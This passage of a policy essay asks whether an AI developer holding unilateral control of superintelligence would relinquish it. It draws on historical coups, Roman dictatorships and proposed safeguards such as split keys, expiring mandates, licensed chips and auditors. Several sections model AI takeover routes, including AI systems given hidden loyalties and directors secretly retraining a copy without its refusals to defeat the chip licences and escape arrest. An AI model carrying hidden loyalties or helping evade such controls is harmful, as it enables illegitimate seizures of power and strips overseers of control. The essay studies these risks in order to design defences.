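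The directors' decision also depends on what would happen to them after they left. If they expected to go to prison, and so valued leaving at 0, they would step down only if p was above 50%. If a guarantee of immunity raised the value of leaving to 6, a p of just over 20% would be enough. Real rulers also have reason to consider this. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) cites figures showing that about 2% of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with more than a third of those who lose power irregularly.

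But people who promise immunity may later gain by breaking that promise. The generals who took power in Turkey in 1980 wrote their own immunity from prosecution into the constitution. Voters removed it in 2010, and in 2014 a court sentenced the coup's leader, Kenan Evren, to life in prison.

The game assumes that the directors want to keep power. If they would rather retire, they will leave without any enforcers. Seth Herd hopes that secure power makes people kinder, which would help if kindness also made the directors willing to leave. But kindness could just as easily make them stay, because the 10 points for staying may include all the good they expect to do. Someone who believes that another year in charge will save millions of lives has a stronger reason to stay than someone who merely enjoys giving orders.

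### Coups that promise elections

Leaders of military coups often promise to hold power only briefly, so this kind of promise can be checked against real cases. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) uses "promissory coup" for the overthrow of an elected government by people who say they are defending democracy and will hold elections as soon as possible. About a third of successful coups against democracies were promissory before 1990, and 85% were afterwards, though the later figure is based on only 13 coups, 11 of them promissory, from Bermeo's supplementary list.

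Bermeo's article examines twelve promissory coups between 1990 and 2012, apparently including Fiji's 2000 coup, which the list puts in a different category. The new rulers eventually held elections in every case except Haiti, where the elected president returned in 1994 only because of foreign intervention. Hondurans voted five months after their coup, but people in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji (after its 2006 coup) waited more than six years for the elections that Bermeo counts.

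Coup leaders can hold an election and still keep power. After six of the eleven coups, the leaders or their allies won the election. Yahya Jammeh, who seized power in Gambia in 1994, held two sham elections before winning one in 2001 that foreign observers accepted. He left in January 2017, after he lost an election and troops from neighbouring countries crossed the border to make him accept the result.

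Opponents of the coup won in the other five cases. Even then, the man who made the promise did not always keep it. Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, who led Niger's 1996 coup, stayed in office until soldiers killed him in a second coup in 1999, and competitive elections followed. Thailand's generals allowed a free election in 2007, and allies of the prime minister they had overthrown won it. But the army took power again in 2014 and made no promise of elections.

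The leaders had usually promised a better democracy as well as a vote, but Bermeo found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights only in Lesotho. So when leaders promised an election "as soon as possible", people could be fairly confident that some election would take place, but could count on little else that they wanted from it.

### How donors changed the answer

Coup leaders' promises to give power back became more common after the Cold War, partly because leaders had more to lose by breaking them. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Most successful coup leaders before 1990 kept power for themselves, but 74% of coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. The published version, *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014), found that this shift came first in the countries that depended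 most on Western aid.

Their model resembles the game above, except that coup leaders care about policy. A leader who tries to keep power gets 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails. If he calls an election, he gets the value he places on the policies of the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. A leader who values those policies at 0.5 will try to keep power if he has an 80% chance of succeeding. If donors threaten to withdraw aid and his chance falls to 40%, he will call an election.

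The same pressure deters some coups. If a coup has a 60% chance of success, attempting it is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 without the donors' threat and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with it. A plotter who gets 0.4 from the present government would act only without the threat. But another plotter who valued the voters' choice at 0.7 would still go ahead, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is more than 0.4.

Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, concludes that the plotters who remain tend to want roughly what the voters want. That makes the 74% harder to interpret, since it combines leaders who gave way under pressure with leaders who did not much mind an election. In his example of exit terms, General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, obtained immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before holding elections in 2011.

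Donors can enforce a promise only while a ruler has no other backer. Goemans thinks their threats began to work because Soviet aid disappeared. Powell and Chacha (2017), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, likewise found that countries more dependent on trade were more likely to democratise after a coup. But a new backer can remove this pressure. After Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered $12 billion, according to an article on Oxford University Press's blog (2016).

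Recent promises to give power back have a poor record. The officers who took power in Mali in 2020 promised elections, found a new military partner in Russia, and kept postponing the vote. In July 2025 the legislature they had appointed gave the junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, a five-year term, renewable without an election.

### Whether coups open the way to democracy

A defender of unilateral control might reply that a broken promise matters less if the seizure still leads to a better outcome, as some political scientists have found that coups do. In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, Thyne and Powell (2016) studied authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008 and concluded that coups promote democratisation, particularly in countries that were otherwise unlikely to democratise. They argue that new rulers have reason to democratise because they need legitimacy and economic growth, and that even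 a failed coup puts pressure on the old ruler to reform.

Findings about whether coups lead to democracy depend on what researchers count. *Good coup, bad coup* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) points out that Thyne and Powell's measure counts only moves across the line into democracy, so it misses coups that make a dictatorship harsher. The article also compared regimes just before 227 successful coups with regimes two years later. In 41% of cases the type of regime was the same, in 40% the regime was less democratic or unstable, and in 18% it was clearly more democratic. Results were better in sub-Saharan Africa after 1990, where more than a third of coups were followed by some liberalisation.

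Coups against dictatorships are the fairest test of the hopeful view that power taken for a limited purpose is given back, because they cannot destroy a democracy. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, and between 1990 and 2015, 40% did. But the most common result in both periods was a new dictatorship (56% in the first and 50% in the second).

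Statistical tests on 285 dictatorships clearly show that coups make new dictatorships more likely, but their effect on democracy is disputed. Comparing years with and without a recent coup within a single regime shows no reliable effect on democratisation. But this method leaves out regimes that came to power in a coup and soon held elections, such as Djibo's in Niger, because they have no years without a recent coup. When the comparison covers a country's whole history, recent coups since 1989 are associated with democratisation. This association therefore depends on a handful of cases.

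Dahl and Gleditsch offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied all countries from 1950 to 2019 and asked whether a coup coincided with a large nonviolent movement demanding a change of regime. They estimate that in non-democracies, a successful coup without such a movement lowers a country's score on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 by about one point in the first year, while a coup that coincides with one raises it by about 1.7 points. Large movements may be more common where a regime is already collapsing, so they may not account for the whole difference. The result still fits the game, because a crowd that has just helped bring down one ruler can credibly threaten the next.

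Most coup leaders are at risk of losing power even without mass protests. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than half last two years and fewer than a quarter last six. The promises to give up power in this record came mostly from people who had good reason to fear removal, and many still broke them.

### Roman dictators

The Roman Republic had a formal process for appointing temporary rulers. In an emergency, the Senate asked one of the two consuls, the annual heads of state, to name a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator could serve for at most six months and normally resigned as soon as he had finished. In the historian Livy's account, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army, and went home after sixteen days. Livy wrote more than four centuries later and the story is partly legend, but Romans appointed dozens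 of dictators over the next 250 years, and none used the office to rule permanently.

A Roman dictator had little chance of staying in power even if he wanted to. He could not appoint himself. The consuls and other officials remained in office beside him, and he needed the Senate for money. His soldiers were mostly farmers who had joined for one campaign and wanted to get back to their land. He also had a public career to return to. He belonged to a small group of families whose members competed for honours all their lives, and he could expect further honours if he resigned promptly.

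Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after winning a civil war. Many soldiers by then owned no land and relied on their general to give them some, so Sulla's army had followed him against Rome. A new law made him dictator with no time limit, to rewrite the laws and reorganise the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

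Yet Sulla resigned within about three years. His resignation is the best Roman example for a defender of the five-year developer, because nobody could have forced him out. He believed he had completed his task, and he could leave safely because he had killed many of his enemies and settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans across Italy. But his resignation did not restore the old limits on power. Within ten years other politicians had reversed much of his constitution, and ambitious generals knew that an army could take Rome.

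Julius Caesar had less reason to resign. His enemies had threatened to prosecute him once he gave up his command, which was one reason he started a civil war in 49 BC. He first held the dictatorship for eleven days, to run elections. Later he received it for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. According to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship. Senators assassinated Caesar weeks after he became dictator for life, and more civil wars ended the Republic.

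The six-month limit worked on the early Roman dictators only because other people could enforce it. Sulla and Caesar also held the title of dictator, but they did not have to break the limit, because their loyal armies let them obtain laws that left it out. The five-year developer's published date is weaker than the Roman limit was, because the directors wrote it themselves and can rewrite it.

### Portugal from 1974 to 1976

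On 25 April 1974, officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew a dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for 48 years. They mainly wanted to end its wars in the African colonies, and Dahl and Gleditsch say that democracy was not a goal at the outset. But the officers promised in their published programme that a constituent assembly would be elected within twelve months. Some officers were close to the Communist Party, and many people expected a Marxist dictatorship instead.

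The officers held the election on schedule, though they tried to limit how much power they would lose by it. In March 1975, after a failed counter-coup, they set up a Council of the Revolution. They then had the main parties sign a pact that guaranteed the military a continuing role whatever the voters decided, and some officers encouraged people to leave their ballots blank. On 25 April 1975, about 92% of registered voters voted, and only about 7% of the ballots were blank or spoiled. The Socialists won 38% of the vote and the Communists about 12%.

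The radicals did not accept this as final. That summer, large anti-communist demonstrations strengthened the moderate officers and, according to research that Dahl and Gleditsch cite, reversed the balance of power inside the military. The European Community made its aid conditional on Portugal becoming a pluralist democracy. In November, troops loyal to the moderates put down a revolt by radical soldiers. The assembly completed a constitution in April 1976, and voters elected a parliament later that month.

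Even then, the military kept some power. The first elected president was General António Ramalho Eanes, who had directed the operation in November, and the Council of the Revolution could still block laws as unconstitutional until parliament abolished it in 1982.

The Bolsheviks had also let an election go ahead and lost it, but they controlled the armed men around the Constituent Assembly. No Portuguese faction controlled the whole army, so any officers who tried to cancel the result would have had to fight other officers, who could claim to be defending the voters' choice. Holding the election early also helped, because no group had yet had time to secure its hold on power. And once Portugal had left its colonies, many officers had got what they wanted from the coup, so staying in power was worth less to them than it had been to Jammeh or Caesar.

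The developer's five-year plan would lack several of these conditions. Its directors would control the decisive weapon through a single chain of command and hold no vote for five years, and their purpose, preventing dangerous AI, would still be unfinished when they were due to step down.

### Rulers who can do without other people

Donors had power over coup leaders who needed money to pay their troops, and Roman farmers could limit a dictator because he had no other army. Officials can also limit a leader by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp gave up within five days.

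Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. They identify three risk factors. First, the head of a state or company could replace soldiers, officials and staff with AI systems loyal to that one person. Second, someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties that other institutions would not notice when they began to rely on those systems. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, so that nobody else could match their planning or protect themselves.

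In the game, each of these lowers p. If the chance of removal falls from 40% to 5%, staying becomes worth 9, and the directors would leave only if a safe retirement were worth more than that. Retirement would probably be worth less than before, because whoever took over would control the same AI and could break any promise of immunity without anyone being able to stop them. A director who trusted every successor to keep such a promise would be taking the same risk that the rest of the world took five years earlier.

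The loss of these checks would probably be gradual. At first the developer would still need its own engineers, repair crews, and the workers at power stations and chip factories, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Robots and automated researchers might replace more of them each year. The enforcers would therefore be weakest in the fifth year, when the promise falls due. This is a reason to prefer an early handover, or one in stages, to a single handover at the end.

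AI could make it easier to remove the directors. If several governments had systems as good as the developer's, they could detect the directors' plan to stay in power and organise against it. If the AI had firm instructions to stop obeying the directors after five years, it could refuse to help them stay. But the first possibility requires the developer to give up its advantage, and the second fails if the directors can change the instructions.

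### Promises by AI developers

No AI company has seized power and then had to decide whether to return it. But several have promised to limit their own power or slow down, and some of those promises have already become hard to keep.

OpenAI's founders discussed the commitment problem in 2017, while they were arguing about who should control a planned for-profit company. Elon Musk had written that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly. In September, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said that OpenAI's purpose was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. Sutskever shared the worry, but thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, even though Musk had said he did not want to control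 the eventual AGI. The letter became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and committed to avoiding uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a project met these conditions, and nobody else could make it stop competing.

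OpenAI has changed its structure several times since it began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, saying it needed billions of dollars that donations could not provide. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. This cap determined who would own most of the wealth if AGI turned out to be enormously profitable.

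The nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees could force a reversal because the company could not work without them. They did so to restore a leader they wanted, so the episode does not show that staff would restrain a bad one. If AI did the research, a company's leaders would no longer have to fear that employees would leave, or be able to count on such a threat to keep them in power.

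In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business, saying that it needed more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, although nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time.

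In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell short of what those models required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

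Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace. That may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge and already had competitors. The main change by 2026 was that rivals were moving faster, so Anthropic would lose more by pausing. It announced the change openly and had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it did not cheat anyone. But people who had relied on the pledge had no way to hold the company to it, and when Anthropic delayed its next model that November, it did so by choice.

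The two companies' records differ as the game would predict. OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control, and officials with legal power over the change made it keep that control, at least formally. No outsider had such power over Anthropic's pledge, and the company withdrew it once it judged the disadvantage of keeping it too great. Neither case involves anything as valuable as control over all transformative AI. The five-year developer's directors could not use Anthropic's reason for changing course in its original form, because they would have stopped all their competitors, but they could say that the competitors would start again as soon as they gave up control.

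## Institutions that could be fixed in advance

OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of the company because two attorneys general could have gone to court over it, but nobody outside Anthropic could hold that company to its pledge to pause. People who want to bind a project that may gain control of transformative AI therefore need a pre-committed institution, a rule or body set up before the transition that binds whoever holds power afterwards. To judge one, it helps to know who can amend it, who enforces it, and what happens if the most powerful party defies it.

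### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Nobody is sure yet who will build superintelligence first. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most contenders would therefore gain from a kind of insurance, in which the winner shares with the losers. They think this applies to power as well as money. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

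The argument weakens as one contender pulls ahead. Suppose two companies are competing for all the power in the world, and each values a share x of it at √x. A company with a chance p of winning everything values the contest at p, so it would accept a guaranteed share of p² instead. Its rival would accept (1 − p)². That leaves

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

for them to bargain over. At even odds this is half of everything. If one company is 90% likely to win it is 18%, and if that company is 99% likely to win it is only about 2%, so a little mistrust would be enough to wreck the deal.

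People who are not contenders have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to offer in this bargain. Bostrom and colleagues appeal to fairness on their behalf. Under their "Risk Compensation Principle", policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially if those people could not collect after the harm had happened, as when a badly built AI kills them.

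### Dividing control among several parties

The simplest way to limit one actor is to require several keyholders to agree before anyone can give the AI a new aim. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret key so that any three of five people can reconstruct it, while any two learn nothing. Deciding how many keyholders should have to agree is harder than splitting the key.

Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power and a 10% chance of refusing a change that the AI needs.

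| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes through | Chance that a needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Different acts can require different numbers of keyholders. One keyholder could be enough to stop the system, while four would have to agree to give it a new aim. But a keyholder who can stop the system alone can demand favours for leaving it on, so a stop might expire after two weeks unless a second keyholder agreed to it.

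The percentages are far too optimistic if the keyholders' mistakes are linked. If one president appointed all five, or they all take advice from the same AI, they will tend to fail together. The chance of an abuse could then be about 10% even if all five have to agree.

The keyholders can usually amend the arrangement themselves, so amending it should need at least as many keys as giving the AI a new aim. Otherwise three of them could vote to let one person decide everything. They also have to enforce it against each other, which works only if none of them can run the AI alone. A country that hosts all the machines can seize them, copy the model and retrain the copy. Belfield's proposed allied partnership would have this weakness, because its clusters would all be in the United States. If the machines were spread over several countries, a defecting country would have to build replacements,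 which would give the others some time to notice and respond.

### Mandates that lapse

After the revolution of 1688, the English parliament let the king discipline his army for only about a year at a time. If he had stopped calling parliament, his officers would have lost the legal power to punish mutiny, and he would soon have run out of money to pay the troops. Parliament has met every year since 1689. The rule gave the king's opponents an advantage, because they could end his power by refusing to renew it and did not have to win a vote to take it away.

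Renewal can also become a habit. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A legislature that can renew a mandate can normally also abolish its expiry date, so the safeguard is weak if the ruler's supporters control the legislature.

With AI, the expiry of a mandate could take effect without any vote or court order. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper, discusses chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. Whoever signs the licences would then enforce the expiry by not renewing them. Developers who defied it would have to break the chips' security or make their own chips, and a superintelligence might manage both if it had enough time.

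The drafters would also have to decide what happens after a lapse. If the AI was running hospitals and power stations by then, the licensers would not dare let it stop, so they would renew almost anything. They could refuse more easily if a lapse put the system into a caretaker mode, keeping existing services going but unable to take on new aims.

### AI that refuses illegitimate orders

Rulers have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people might refuse. AI could replace them. Anthropic tries to preserve this check in Claude's constitution, a long document published in January 2026 that it uses in training to shape the model's values. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Signs of legitimacy include a process that people widely recognise as fair, accountability to courts and elections, and openness. The five-year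 developer's order to halt every rival project in the world would lack at least the first two.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law for anyone, particularly when they work for a government, since obedient agents without this limit would be ideal henchmen. This standard is more definite than legitimacy because laws can be looked up. But a ruler who controls the legislature can rewrite them, and no law yet specifies who may halt AI projects worldwide.

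Anthropic trains the models and can amend the constitution whenever it likes. It wants Claude to stop helping and become passive if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct, but even then not to resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, since nobody can yet verify an AI's values, and a model that fought correction would be very dangerous if its training had gone wrong. But the limit also means that if Claude refused an order from Anthropic's directors, they could train a version that obeys. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones.

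This kind of refusal is most useful against one executive acting in secret, who would have to hide a whole training run from colleagues. It gives much less protection against a united board with automated researchers. Split control could help here, if retraining the model required the agreement of keyholders outside the company. The outsiders would also have to guard against deception, because someone could show the AI a forged court order or divide a plan into tasks that each looked harmless.

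*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that a company that writes its AI's constitution makes serious political choices for the public without democratic input. Abiri would have citizens draft the principles through assemblies and public hearings, require developers to use them in training every frontier model in the country, and set up AI courts. The public would control amendments to the constitution, and the state would enforce it. This would restrain a company, but it would do less against a government that had captured the courts and the drafting process. It would also produce a separate constitution for each country, while the five-year developer's system would affect every country.

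### Sharing the winnings

Companies could also promise in advance to share extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that a company sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's output.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and under the clause a company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of the next $900 billion, and 20% of anything above that, up to $10 trillion. A company that made $5 trillion would owe $9 billion plus $800 billion, about 16% of its profit. A company with today's profits would owe little or nothing, which is why directors might agree to such a clause now.

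The parties to the contract can amend it, and courts can enforce it if somebody has the right to sue. A company could reduce what it owes by moving profits to an affiliate or reinvesting them indefinitely. OpenAI has already removed a cap on its investors' returns that was supposed to direct extreme profits to its nonprofit. The clause also depends on a powerful company still selling things. A company whose machines could make whatever its directors wanted might report no profit, and a court would have trouble collecting from it.

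A company that paid everything it owed under a windfall clause would still keep its power. The payments may make people richer, but they would not give the public any say over what the AI does next.

In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, which would share the gains through ownership. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would depend on the host government and its courts for protection, and could do little if that government nationalised the company. People with no savings would get nothing directly. Bostrom says the model is mainly for the near term or an intermediate stage, as an alternative to something like a Manhattan Project, and is not primarily a design for the world after AGI. The five-year developer would therefore still need a plan for the aftermath.

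### Outside auditors

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the most prominent attempt so far to have outsiders oversee AI companies from within. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

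The companies can drop or reinterpret these promises because the accord is not a law. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company hires its own auditors.

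After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Before then, the Federal Trade Commission may provide some indirect enforcement. It is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might easily bring a case against a company that advertised an audit and never held one.

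The accord would still do little about the five-year developer. It specifically names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. An auditor could report that the developer's system was secure, accurate and perfectly obedient, but directors who planned to take over would want those same qualities. The last layer of oversight is a committee of the board, and in this case the board itself needs restraining.

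Auditors would be more useful if they had to check whose orders a model obeys and whether anyone had trained it to secretly serve someone else. They would also need the right to publish their findings and some protection against dismissal. Auditors still could not stop the directors, but governments and employees would get a warning in time to act.

### Principles first, details later

South Africa decided in two stages what would follow apartheid. In 1993 the white minority government still controlled the army and civil service, but the African National Congress (ANC) expected to win any free election. The government wanted guarantees before it gave up power, while the ANC thought only an elected assembly had the right to write a constitution.

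They agreed on an interim constitution with a list of principles, eventually 34, that the final text had to respect. These included equal voting rights, independent courts and some powers for the provinces. An elected assembly would then write the details and pass them by a two-thirds majority, and a new Constitutional Court would check the result against the principles, which the new parliament could not amend. Every party that won at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could also claim places in the cabinet for up to five years, which made losing power less frightening for the old rulers.

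The ANC won about 63% of the vote in April 1994, and the assembly adopted a constitution in May 1996. That September the court refused to certify it. The judges found that most of the text complied, but that it gave the provinces too little power, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, and did not protect watchdogs such as the auditor-general well enough from dismissal. The assembly passed a corrected text in October and the court approved it in December.

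The court had no soldiers, so it depended on the ANC's willingness to obey. The ANC had good reason to, because it would govern under either text and still needed investors, white-led businesses, and an army and civil service that it had just inherited, all of which it would have put at risk by defying the court. The case is encouraging for two-stage settlements, but a ruler who could replace all those people with machines would have much less to lose by ignoring the judges.

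Forethought proposes another two-stage settlement, the satellite consortium Intelsat, as a model for an international AGI project. In 1964 the United States led the world in communications satellites, and other countries wanted a share in the technology without permanent American control. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement. The American company Comsat managed the system and had about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's share, so it could not make them alone. The members also agreed to negotiate permanent terms within a few years.

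The negotiations began in 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreement came into force in February 1973. It capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40%, gave each country one vote in an assembly, and gradually moved management from Comsat to an international staff. The strongest member therefore gave up most of its formal control through a process it had accepted in advance.

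It had a good reason to, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, and America's satellites would have been nearly useless without foreign partners. An AI project that could make its own chips and run its own factories would not have that need. The interim agreement would have stayed in force if the talks had failed, which gave Comsat a reason to delay. A treaty for AI should reverse that default, so that the strongest member loses powers if it blocks a permanent agreement.

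### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, shows what could happen without an arrangement of this kind. In its more hopeful ending, developers keep control of superintelligence, but a committee of about ten government officials and company executives directs it. The members can outvote each other, which is better than one person ruling alone. But nobody outside the committee can amend or enforce its rules, and no one can stop a majority of members who join together.

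AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* ("Plan A"), published in July 2026, recommends how to avoid both that ending and human extinction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo sets out the plan's four principles: buy time, publish all frontier AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and make progress reversible.

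Publishing the research is partly meant to prevent abuses of power by letting the public see what values a company was putting into its AI. Letting others catch up would keep any one company or president from controlling the only large AI workforce. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator, and everyone could verify what the others were doing.

To make the deal reversible, each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build them where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, so neither could use the slowdown to prepare for a faster race. Neither government could change the terms alone, but each could punish the other without going to war. This improves on deterrence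 by sabotage because the target has accepted the threat beforehand and knows what will trigger it.

The physical part looks feasible. Kokotajlo's team estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, mainly because large data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records. The team thinks the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But it gives something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

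Many critics doubt that America and China would sign the treaty. Zvi collects several of their arguments in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One is that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that left it permanently behind, while America would insist on keeping its lead, so no terms would satisfy both. Zvi replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed. That is true, but it doesn't help predict which ones will be.

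The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the proposal is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks that such close control over computing is itself authoritarian and violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution. Zvi answers that limits on computing are hardly comparable to the worst governments in history, and that Naam offers no alternative that would work if superintelligence is near. I think Naam has identified a real drawback, because inspectors who know where every large group of chips is could help a future government find its opponents' computers, whatever the treaty was for.

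Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, notes that under Plan A any one of two to five actors could cause a worldwide shortage of computing power, including for itself. He prefers this to a system that lets a few actors cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves. He also suggests that sceptics and worriers agree now on what would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%, since each side expects events to prove it right. Zvi asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, because people have often crossed red lines that once seemed obvious.

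Restricting what AI researchers publish could protect people from reckless amateurs but leave them more exposed to the US and Chinese governments. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement expects open research to lead to an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence, and would prefer to restrict publication. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of the algorithm, each could run it secretly and neither could check on the other.

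Nate Soares thinks researchers working with AI would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment, so he expects Plan A to fail as written. He still sees some value in trying it, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development entirely.

The kill switches protect America and China from each other, but they don't protect Americans or Chinese from their own governments, or anyone else if the two governments cooperate. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work and most live partly on a dividend from the state. Kokotajlo himself warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Open research and competing companies would help those citizens notice an abuse, but without jobs they could no longer go on strike against it.

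### A five-year mandate for the developer

Suppose governments draw up a mandate for the five-year developer two years before its system is ready, while a competitor might still finish first. The company's control would no longer be strictly unilateral, because others would have agreed to its role. The mandate lets it stop dangerous training runs and do nothing else. Five outside keyholders supervise the company: its home government, the main rival state, and three groups of countries that have no frontier developer.

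The mandate lasts for six months at a time, like a Roman dictator's, and ends for good after ten terms. Three of the five keyholders must agree to each renewal. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing each time, a mandate that ought to continue has about a 7% chance of ending too early over nine renewals. Requiring four to agree would raise that chance to 53%. Four keyholders would still have to agree before anyone could retrain the AI or widen its powers.

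When the mandate ends, the system goes into caretaker mode and the company hands it to a custodian. The drafters name the custodian on the first day, and the keyholders can replace that custodian if a more legitimate one emerges. This prevents the directors from staying in power by arguing that nobody is ready to succeed them.

Three kinds of enforcer would stand behind the expiry date. The chips would be in several keyholders' territory and would need fresh licences. The AI itself would have learned to refuse the directors' orders after a lapse, with the keyholders' inspectors watching the training. Governments could also arrest directors who refused to go. In the earlier game, the directors did better by leaving if the chance of forced removal was above 30%. If each enforcer separately had only a 20% chance of removing them, the combined chance would be

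1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

and they would leave. With one enforcer the chance would be only 20%, and they would stay.

The weakest point is the assumption that the enforcers are separate, because one hidden training run could defeat them all at once. The directors might secretly train a copy of the AI without the refusals, and that copy could break the chip licences and protect the directors from arrest. The inspectors inside the training centres therefore matter more than anything else in the mandate, and they have to do their work before the system is powerful. I would spend most of the money on inspections, and would not let the first term begin until inspectors from rival countries agreed that they had seen every large training run.

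### Objections to fixing rules early

Early rules can entrench mistakes. The drafters of the American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. They gave each state equal votes in the Senate, and no state can lose that equality without its own consent. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. If machines reliably enforced a rule like that, people could not overturn it even by revolution.

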